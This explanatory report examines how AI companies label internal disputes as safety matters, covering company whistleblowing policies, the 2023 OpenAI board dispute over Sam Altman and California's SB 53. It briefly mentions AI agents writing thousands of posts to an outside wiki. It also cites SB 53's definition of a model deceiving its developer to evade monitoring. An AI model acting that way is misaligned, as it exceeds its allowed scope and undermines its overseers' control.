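# How AI organizations decide whether an internal dispute counts as a safety matter

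## What the label on an internal dispute decides

An internal dispute is a disagreement between people or bodies within one organization, its board included, over a decision, a risk or someone's conduct. AI companies have many such disputes and classify them as personal, commercial, safety, or several of these at once. Sometimes a compliance officer writes the category on a form. More often nobody writes it down, and the category shows only in how the company handles the matter, such as whether a complaint goes to the personnel office or to the people who test models. Written or not, this label determines who investigates the dispute, how far up the organization it goes, whom the complainant may safely tell and who has to answer for the result.

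Any industry with dangerous products has this problem, but it is worse in AI because employees are often the only people who can see a fault before release, and much of what worries them breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An employee who reports such a risk depends mostly on how the company classifies the complaint.

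### A test cut from ten days to three

In a hypothetical case, a company about to release a new model plans to spend ten days testing whether it will help a user break into computer systems. The company then moves the launch up by a week, and the manager in charge cuts the test to three days. That is enough time for the standard set of questions but not for the slower work of trying to get around the model's safeguards. The company's written safety framework requires the test but does not specify its length.

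A researcher on the testing team objects in a meeting. The exchange gets heated, and that evening the researcher emails the manager. Most of the email is about the seven missing days, but the last paragraph is about the manager's habit of talking over the researcher in front of the team.

Nobody disputes these facts. The manager calls the matter a scheduling issue, and the researcher calls it a safety issue. A colleague who attended the meeting calls it a personality clash, since the two have got on badly for months.

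These three people are doing what scholars of organizations call sensemaking, in which people in an unclear situation settle on an account of what is happening and then act on it. The action they take here depends on whose account prevails. If the manager's does, nobody opens a file, because a change of schedule doesn't need one.

The email is also a mixed complaint, one that contains both a personal grievance and a claim about danger or wrongdoing. Mixed complaints are easy to relabel because the recipient can truthfully describe them as either. As Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out, technology companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee. The researcher in this case is plausibly both.

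### Six places the complaint could go

Escalation means passing a matter to someone with more authority or independence than the people in dispute. The researcher's email could go to any of six places, some higher up than others. A few of the details below come from OpenAI's published rules, and the rest are ordinary practice in American firms.

| Route | Who investigates | Who sees the file | What record remains | Complainant's protection | Who answers for the outcome |
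|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel office | A personnel investigator | Personnel staff, the manager's superior, sometimes lawyers | A conduct case about two employees | Company ban on retaliation; employment law if the complaint alleges harassment or discrimination | The superior who decides on discipline |
| Line management | Nobody, formally | Whoever got the email | Messages and a revised schedule | Company ban on retaliation, hard to invoke without a record | The manager or the manager's superior |
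| Legal or compliance | Compliance staff or company lawyers | A small need-to-know group | A case file, possibly privileged | Company ban; statute if the report alleges a breach of law | The head of compliance and the managers who accept the findings |
| Safety review body | Technical staff | Reviewers and senior leaders | A risk judgement attached to the model | Company ban; statute in a few cases | The reviewers, or the leaders who overrule them |
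| Board | A committee, often with outside lawyers | Directors and their lawyers | Minutes, sometimes a report | Company ban; statute in a few cases | The directors |
| Regulator | Public officials | Officials, later perhaps a court | A government file | Statute, if the report fits it | The agency for its inquiry, the company for its conduct |

The larger difference is the question someone asks at each stop. A personnel investigator wants to know how two employees treated each other, so the investigator interviews people from the meeting and may well conclude that the manager was rude. The investigator would record the seven days only as the subject of the argument, if at all, because a personnel investigator cannot judge whether three days of testing are enough.

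The manager's superior wants to know whether the launch plan still works. Going to the superior is the quickest route and often the best, because the people involved know the model and can restore the seven days the same afternoon. It also leaves the fewest records. If the company later dismisses the researcher, the email and a few chat messages may be the only proof that anyone raised a safety objection.

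Compliance staff and lawyers ask whether anyone broke a rule. The framework requires a test and a test took place, so they could close this case within a week. They also work for the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass a complaint to the government. A company may also claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, over its lawyers' discussions of a report. The researcher might then be unable to get the best evidence for a retaliation claim.

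The members of a safety review body are the only people likely to ask whether three days are enough. They judge a model's risks before release, as OpenAI's deployment safety board did for certain models. They would read the test plan and judge the model, regardless of who had complained. How much their judgement counts varies between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety, urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal review body. The Index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

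Directors would ask whether the executives are managing risk properly. One shortened test is a small thing to bring to a board, unless the researcher can show that it is one of several or that a senior executive ordered it. A board can overrule a chief executive, which nobody lower in the company can do, but directors learn most of what they know about the company from the same executives.

For a regulator, much depends on whether the researcher has made a protected disclosure, which is a report of danger or wrongdoing that the law forbids an employer to punish. Statutes differ on what qualifies. In its comments on whistleblower protection, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the legal think tank LawAI lists American laws that protect reports of risk whether or not anyone broke a company policy. A federal civil servant, for example, must reasonably believe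 that the disclosure is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, covers both violations and risks. Ganz and Koch explain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that all employees may report breaches of the act or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only a subset may report the existence of such a risk. The researcher has seven missing days and no finding of danger, and would struggle to qualify on either ground.

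Most people try the internal routes first. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally. Doing so can leave them unprotected. AIWI's assessment notes that the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report internally but not to the Commission. It also cites research on federal whistleblower law in which more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases involved someone who had reported internally. That figure does not establish that internal reporting is riskier, because if most people start there, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even where it is no riskier than reporting externally.

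What record survives also depends on the incident taxonomy, the set of categories and definitions a reporting system uses to sort events. If no category fits a shortened test, the researcher has nowhere to file it, and when another manager shortens another test next spring, nobody will connect the two. AI companies are still writing these categories. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended), but only after the episode that would have required it.

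### What OpenAI's rules provide

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first of the leading companies to publish its internal reporting rules, and its current version is the fullest any of them has published. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers two kinds of report. The first is misconduct, which means violating law, regulation or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. The policy excludes "purely interpersonal issues" unless they involve a violation of policy or law. The second is an AI safety concern, which means any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Examples include gaps in "launch processes" and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

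The seven missing days would clearly count as an AI safety concern. The last paragraph of the email would not fall under any category unless the manager's behaviour amounted to bullying or harassment, which are both on the misconduct list.

The two kinds of report then follow different procedures. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days, and in serious cases OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

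OpenAI prefers that people first raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions. If someone escalates a concern, the Compliance team reviews it with subject-matter experts to establish whether the right decision makers are acting on enough information. The reviewers may refer the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or they may conclude that it is "a business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have made or are making. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, but it commits Compliance to telling an anonymous reporter when the review has ended.

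OpenAI's written rules let Compliance reclassify a safety concern as a business decision. In the invented case, Compliance would check that the manager had the authority to cut the test and knew what the cut left out, and both may well be true. The review would address whether three days were enough only if one of the experts pressed the question.

This arrangement is defensible. OpenAI describes the assessment of safety concerns as "high context" work, open to good-faith disagreement, and formally investigating a colleague over every technical argument would discourage people from having them. But a breach of law on AI safety, or an intentional breach of OpenAI's own AI safety policies, counts as misconduct, which does get a formal investigation. As a side effect, a researcher who wants an investigation has a reason to accuse the manager of breaking a rule on purpose, which makes a dispute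 about testing more personal.

OpenAI provides no appeal from either process. AIWI found none in the January 2026 text, and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including one to give Compliance a central role instead of relying heavily on the legal team. It could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, the personnel office and the executives.

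OpenAI (2026) says the policy protects employees' rights to make "protected disclosures". The policy covers more than that term does in most law, since it includes concerns about lawful products. It is also weaker. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company explicitly says it does and does not disclaim that right in the employment contract. OpenAI forbids retaliation and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company first. But it does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so if the researcher's next review is poor, the two sides could disagree about whether it was retaliation or performance management.

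### What the other companies have published

Anthropic has published a procedure only for reporting breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its commitments on managing the risks of its most capable models, now in version 3.4. It released the procedure after November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) still listed the company as having no public policy. AIWI stressed that the first published version of the procedure was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the scaling policy, and staff could file them anonymously through an outside company's system.

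In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That would suit the researcher, who is concerned about a shortened test that no rule clearly forbids. If the answer is no, the researcher has to turn to the wider internal whistleblowing policy. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that this policy covers potential violations of law, company policies and the company's standards. It also said its rules cover credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken. That is the researcher's situation, but people outside the company can't read the wording. The Institute gave Anthropic zero out of ten on appeals, but it also gives that score when it finds no information.

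Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Its staff come under Google's Code of Conduct, in which Google tells employees and the extended workforce where they can take concerns and promises not to retaliate. Google has told the Institute more in company surveys, and is the only one of the nine companies in the Index to score above zero on appeals, with five out of ten. Outsiders cannot check what Google excludes or who sorts the reports.

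Meta shares its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy only with its own personnel, though it summarizes the policy in its public Code of Conduct. It does publish its harassment policy, so outsiders can study its rules for personal grievances more closely than its rules for safety complaints. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it is also developing a protocol for AI risks. Employees would be able to anonymously report noncompliance with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and any specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. All reports would end up with an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If the Chief AI Officer is also responsible for launch dates, which seems likely, the researcher's complaint would reach someone with a stake in the deadline that caused it, and Meta scored zero on appeals.

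xAI has published no policy either. It told the Institute in late 2025 that a non-public one exists, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and it did not answer the 2026 survey. It has stated that employees have protections when they take "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. A shortened test is hardly that. In the same 2025 survey, according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also described who oversees its whistleblowing function, how independently that function can investigate, what the policy covers and how staff can report. Outsiders cannot check those answers against the policy itself. xAI too scored zero on appeals.

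The Institute's scores need to be read with some care. It gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy says Compliance can write back to an anonymous reporter through its Integrity Line without learning who they are. Readers can easily catch such an error when a company publishes its rules. But when AIWI ran a campaign asking AI companies to publish their policies, one of them, which The Information does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

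Even the published rules don't show what happens to complaints. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for having a documentation system with a full audit trail and for measuring outcomes, such as how long investigations take and how often people who report concerns appeal. Some companies may keep such records privately, but unless the records are published, nobody outside OpenAI can count how many safety concerns its Compliance team has closed as business decisions.

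## How the 2023 OpenAI board dispute was labelled

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. Directors and executives disagreed about whether the dismissal had anything to do with safety. Companies seldom show outsiders how they classify internal disputes, but OpenAI's directors and executives explained the dismissal in public statements and a leaked memo, and several later had to explain it under oath because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company.

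OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Altman sat on that board with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the outside directors voted Altman out. Nobody in the company ranked above both sides, so nobody was responsible for deciding what the dispute was about, and explanations accumulated for two and a half years.

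| Date | Who gave it | Explanation | Place of safety in it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2023 | The board | Altman was not candid with the directors | Not cited as a reason | Company document |
| 18 Nov 2023 | Sutskever | The mission required it | Implied, to some staff | Press account of a meeting |
| 18 Nov 2023 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Communication broke down | Ruled out | Leaked company document |
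| 19 Nov 2023 | Emmett Shear, interim chief executive | None offered | "Specific disagreement" ruled out | Public post |
| March 2024 | WilmerHale, a law firm | Trust broke down | Product safety ruled out | Company summary |
| May 2024 | Toner and McCauley | Altman misled the board and resisted oversight | Part of what the board oversaw | Article and podcast |
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, new directors | As WilmerHale found | Ruled out | Article |
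| May 2026 | Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | Altman managed badly and was not always truthful | A safety review was one example | Sworn testimony |

### Four explanations in three days

The directors spoke first, announcing that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in exercising their responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example and did not cite safety, but they restated the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most things) benefits all humanity. Staff could read the mission statement as boilerplate or as a hint that the dispute was about safety.

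According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Sutskever suggested at a staff meeting the day after Altman's removal that the board had needed to remove Altman if OpenAI's AGI was to benefit everyone. Some employees took this to mean that the board thought OpenAI was moving too fast.

Later that Saturday Lightcap told them otherwise in a memo, reproduced in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says*. He wrote that management could say "definitively" that the board had not acted over "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called the matter a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. This description also stopped short of accusing one person, as "not consistently candid" had done, because a breakdown in communication could be anyone's fault.

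Lightcap was not a director, and he had little basis for the word "definitively". By his own account, the announcement had surprised management, which had spoken with the board several times to understand its reasons and was still doing so. He also had a business to keep stable, and in the same memo he assured staff that OpenAI's position was strong and that Microsoft, its main investor, remained committed.

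Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive on Sunday, posted that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". Read strictly, his statement doesn't rule out that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them about safety decisions, even if they disagreed with none of the decisions themselves.

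Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* cites an unnamed person familiar with the board's thinking, who said that no single incident led to Altman's dismissal. According to this person, the directors saw safe development as their main job and felt they couldn't do it if they couldn't trust the information Altman gave them. This account comes from one anonymous source, though Toner's later testimony agrees that there was no single cause. The directors' announcement did not link their distrust of Altman to safety, so staff had to choose between a vague charge and two executives' assurances that safety was not the reason.

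By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned. Platformer judged that the successive statements had all but exonerated Altman. That seems right but incomplete. The board's claim to overrule a successful chief executive rested on its duty to put safe AI ahead of money, and staff had now heard twice that safety wasn't the issue. But Altman was also popular, investors had valued the company at up to $90 billion, and many employees must have feared for their jobs and shares whatever the board's reasons were. Hearing that the dispute wasn't about safety probably made the letter easier to sign, though nobody can say how many signatures depended on it.

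Sutskever also signed. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he later testified he had done so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In an earlier deposition, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, he described a meeting after the dismissal at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not agree then. The dispute therefore involved more than poor communication, since they disagreed about whether the mission might justify losing the company.

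The first people to leave did not divide neatly into a safety camp and a commercial one. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman but meant to keep as president, quit that Friday. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report of three more departures: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Szymon Sidor, a researcher for seven years, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI. Madry's departure within hours would be surprising if the board had acted for the safety staff against the rest. After Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, leaving D'Angelo as the only remaining director of the four who had voted for dismissal.

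### What WilmerHale ruled out

Toner, one of the directors who made the decision, rejected one of the labels soon after stepping down. In a post that Fortune (2023) quotes, she wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work and that "our decision was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Lawyers later also found that the pace of development had not been the reason.

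A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dispute. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale evaluated management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, along with others it identified itself.

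WilmerHale found that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between them. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out worries about how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, about the company's money, and about what it had told customers, investors and business partners.

WilmerHale ruled out concern over what OpenAI had told three groups of outsiders as a reason for the dismissal, but the board's complaint was about what Altman had told the board. The firm didn't contradict the directors on that point. It concluded that their public statement of 17 November had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". Someone could accept every exclusion in the summary and still believe that the board dismissed Altman for misleading it.

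OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review contains no finding on whether Altman misled the board. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Those conclusions are consistent with Altman having deceived nobody, or with his having deceived the directors in ways that another board might have tolerated.

"Product safety" is also a narrow phrase. A director can believe that every product on sale is safe and still worry about being given false information about which products the company has reviewed. Some people think candour toward a board like OpenAI's is a safety matter, but WilmerHale's summary does not resolve that question.

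The firm was more critical of the board's procedure. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which described a "deliberative review". Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified in 2025 that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A fuller inquiry might not have supported the dismissal, but it would have required the directors to write down their allegations, and Lightcap would have had less freedom to describe them on the board's behalf.

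OpenAI published only a summary of the lawyers' inquiry, and there may be no full report. Tech Brew, describing an investigation by The New Yorker, says the inquiry never produced a written one. Critics usually complain that OpenAI kept the full report secret. If there is no written report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers decided which concerns counted as safety matters, and future directors may be no better able to.

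Labelling the dispute a failure of trust and governance also shaped the remedy. The committee expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board. OpenAI added three directors, adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. These were sensible responses to such a failure, but they did not change how OpenAI reviewed models before release.

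### The former directors and their successors

Toner and McCauley did not give a fuller account until May 2024, when they stood by the dismissal in an article for *The Economist*. They cited the board's duty to oversee the company independently and to guard its "public-interest mission". According to The Decoder's summary, they accused Altman of working against board oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

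Toner gave details in a podcast interview the same week. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example was that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, but that the four directors eventually concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

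Another former director, Shivon Zilis, supported the ChatGPT example under oath in 2026. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account largely matches that of the other director, who had different loyalties.

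Toner's account of the final weeks is harder to check. She said that after she co-published a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. He thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He didn't remember the specifics of that discussion, so his testimony shows that there was an effort to remove her but doesn't establish whether Altman lied as part of it.

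The new board replied in *The Economist* within days. In *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Kachwala (2024) describes the reply as rejecting the claim that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary. Taylor and Summers relied on the list of reasons for the dismissal that WilmerHale had ruled out. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and consistently collegial with his management team during six months of almost daily contact.

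Neither point rebuts Toner and McCauley's main charge, which concerned honesty and oversight. The list of exclusions does not cover those subjects, and Altman's openness with directors who had just reinstated him is weak evidence of how he treated those who dismissed him. But the former directors had published few specifics and no documents, so someone who distrusted both sides in May 2024 had little evidence to judge by.

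More people were leaving by then, and some gave safety as a reason. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, resigned that month over resources that he said management had promised and not delivered. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Toner and McCauley cited the loss of senior safety staff as a bad sign for the company's ability to govern itself. Leike's reasons for resigning should not be taken as the board's reasons for acting in November 2023, because he was not a director and took no part in the vote.

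On 28 May, two days before the new board's reply appeared, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee led by directors. The company still maintained that safety had played no part in the 2023 board dispute.

### The GPT-4 Turbo review

One small part of the dispute was clearly about a safety procedure. In 2023, Altman and Murati had to settle whether OpenAI's deployment safety board should review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, before its release.

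In May 2026 the court in Musk's lawsuit played a video of Murati's deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need the review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". A lawyer also asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023. She paused for a long time and said "not always".

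Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. According to AI Directory, Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and she made sure that the model went through the deployment safety board anyway. The evidence for that last step is a brief second-hand summary of the testimony. If the summary is right, this conversation did not lead to GPT-4 Turbo being released without a review, because Murati checked what Altman had told her instead of relying on it. She had good reason to check, since the board said when it made her interim chief executive that she already led OpenAI's research, product and safety functions.

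The directors had learned of the episode before they voted. Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo at the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. One section is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board). All the screenshots in it came from Murati.

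With that title, Sutskever presented the chief executive's alleged attempt to avoid a safety review as a case of lying, even though the memo was written for directors whose main duty was safe development. This may explain how WilmerHale could investigate the dismissal and find no concern about product safety in it. Lightcap's broader claim, that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices, fits the memo much less well. The memo had 51 other pages, and it doesn't show how much weight the four directors gave that section.

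Sutskever also kept the complaint from anyone who might have checked it. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". During that time, he did not ask Kwon what Kwon had said about GPT-4 Turbo.

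### OpenAI's answer

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, focused on that omission when she questioned Sutskever in his deposition. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the deployment safety board. He said he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but only through "secondhand knowledge", which he now regarded as "an invitation for further investigation". Eddy also asked whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel at the time, and he couldn't remember Kwon's title. If Kwon had already moved to another post, Altman might have been passing on a different lawyer's view.

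These questions seriously weakened Sutskever's memo as evidence, but they affected Murati's testimony much less because she had spoken to both men herself. A statement from Kwon would help settle the point, but the report has only Murati's account of what he told her and Sutskever's account of what Murati said.

Altman testified in general terms that he disagreed with witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. Ortutay and O'Brien do not report him giving his own account of what the lawyers had said about GPT-4 Turbo. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, he said of his dealings with the directors, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and expressed regret for what he called misunderstandings. He also acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion", which is close to WilmerHale's description.

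OpenAI also defended its broader safety record through testimony from Jeremy Kolter, a director and AI safety researcher. He said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, and that in his experience it had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could testify about OpenAI's later practice but not about this review.

Published accounts describe two more alleged lapses over reviews besides the GPT-4 Turbo conversation. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists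 the deployment of GPT-4 in India, before the deployment safety board had reviewed it, among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, objected to that release because of the precedent it set.

Hagey's version depends on insiders whom outsiders can't question. But if the 2022 incident happened as described, the directors depended on Altman and a few others to tell them what a committee had approved. Murati, by contrast, could check the claim about the lawyers in the GPT-4 Turbo conversation by asking a lawyer.

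### Did Murati call it a management problem?

Some accounts of the trial have Murati saying that the main concern was management chaos, not safety. Her testimony was close to this. She testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had a very hard job in a complex organization, and she wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her. Reuters also reported her saying that Altman was "creating chaos" and telling different people opposite things. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) attributes the chaos to Musk instead. This looks like a mistake, since Musk left the board in 2018 and the lawyers were asking Murati about her work under Altman.

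The report is accurate about how she classified her complaint, but it is misleading if it implies that the complaint did not involve safety, because one of her examples was a false statement about a safety review. Reuters and Dupré do not report that she ranked safety below management. She seems to have thought that a superior had made her job harder in the GPT-4 Turbo conversation, and that job included safety.

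Murati's conduct at the time was consistent with that view. Although most of Sutskever's screenshots came from her, she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her support for Altman is some evidence that she didn't consider him a danger to the public, though she may have thought he was one and that OpenAI's collapse would be worse.

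Toner and McCauley used a different label for much the same behaviour. In her video testimony, Toner said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She traced the decision to Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. An executive who misleads the managers under him creates a management problem, but the directors supervised Altman, so for them the same habit was a problem of oversight.

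### What the verdict decided

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment over the company's shift from charity to profit-making. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The jurors needed to consider only dates. They made no finding on whether Altman had lied to Murati or the directors, whether the directors had been right to dismiss him, or whether the dispute had been about safety. The dismissal came up at trial mainly as evidence of Altman's character. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes how Musk's lawyers used it to argue that even OpenAI's own board hadn't trusted him. One of the lawyers, Steven Molo, put it to Altman that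 former colleagues had accused him of lying about safety processes. The judge told jurors that such questions were not evidence, though press accounts can make them look like it.

The testimony is still more useful than the verdict for classifying the dispute. Murati, Toner and Sutskever testified under penalty of perjury, whereas Lightcap faced no such penalty when he wrote "definitively". But lawyers chose the questions to win or defeat a claim about a charity's money. An appeal court could revive that claim and a second jury could decide it without either ruling on what Altman told Murati about OpenAI's lawyers.

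## The narrow view, on which a dispute needs a specific danger or a broken rule

On the narrow view, an internal dispute is a safety matter only if someone involved can point to a specific danger or a broken rule. Managers or the personnel office handle everything else. Most arguments about schedules would not count, and neither would the 2023 OpenAI dismissal if WilmerHale was right that concern about product safety did not motivate it. Judges and legislators have often adopted some version of this view when deciding which complaints the law should protect, and their reasons apply fairly well to companies.

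### Why a threshold helps

An employee who is thinking of going over a manager's head needs to know beforehand whether they will be protected. They can check a list of named dangers and written rules before they act. A general promise to protect "safety concerns" is harder to rely on, because two honest people can disagree about whether a dispute over a launch date counts as one, and the employee may learn the answer only after losing the job.

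Few people are qualified to investigate complaints about AI. Ganz and Koch wrote that the California Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert, which suggests it had little expertise. They also cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. An office with so few experts could not look into every disputed test plan. Companies are short of qualified investigators too, because the people able to judge whether three days of testing are enough are mostly the ones doing the testing.

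If every choice that affected safety were a safety matter, managers at an AI company would have few ordinary decisions left. They have to pick a release date, for example, and any date leaves some tests undone. Judges on the Federal Circuit considered a similar kind of decision in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about a police chief. They called the division of a law enforcement budget "a quintessential management decision", even though any such decision could be said to put the public at some risk.

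People who are losing an argument also have a reason to call it a safety matter if that label gets their complaint to the board and makes them harder to dismiss. The same court wrote in 1999 that the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA), which covers federal civil servants, "is not a weapon in arguments over policy," and it quotes the line in a later opinion on the legal website FindLaw. AI companies publish no figures on how often staff present ordinary quarrels as safety complaints, so this argument depends more on incentives than on evidence. But employees also have an interest in keeping the label narrow, because if enough people misuse it, the next researcher with a real finding will have a harder time getting anyone to listen.

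### Who can report what under SB 53

California's SB 53 draws this line for AI companies in some detail. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the act. The act's whistleblower provisions, mostly in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, have been in force since January 2026. They bind "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

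Such a company may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting that its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the transparency rules in the rest of the act. It also may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

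A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Legislators listed four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or tampering with them, that causes injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
- a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

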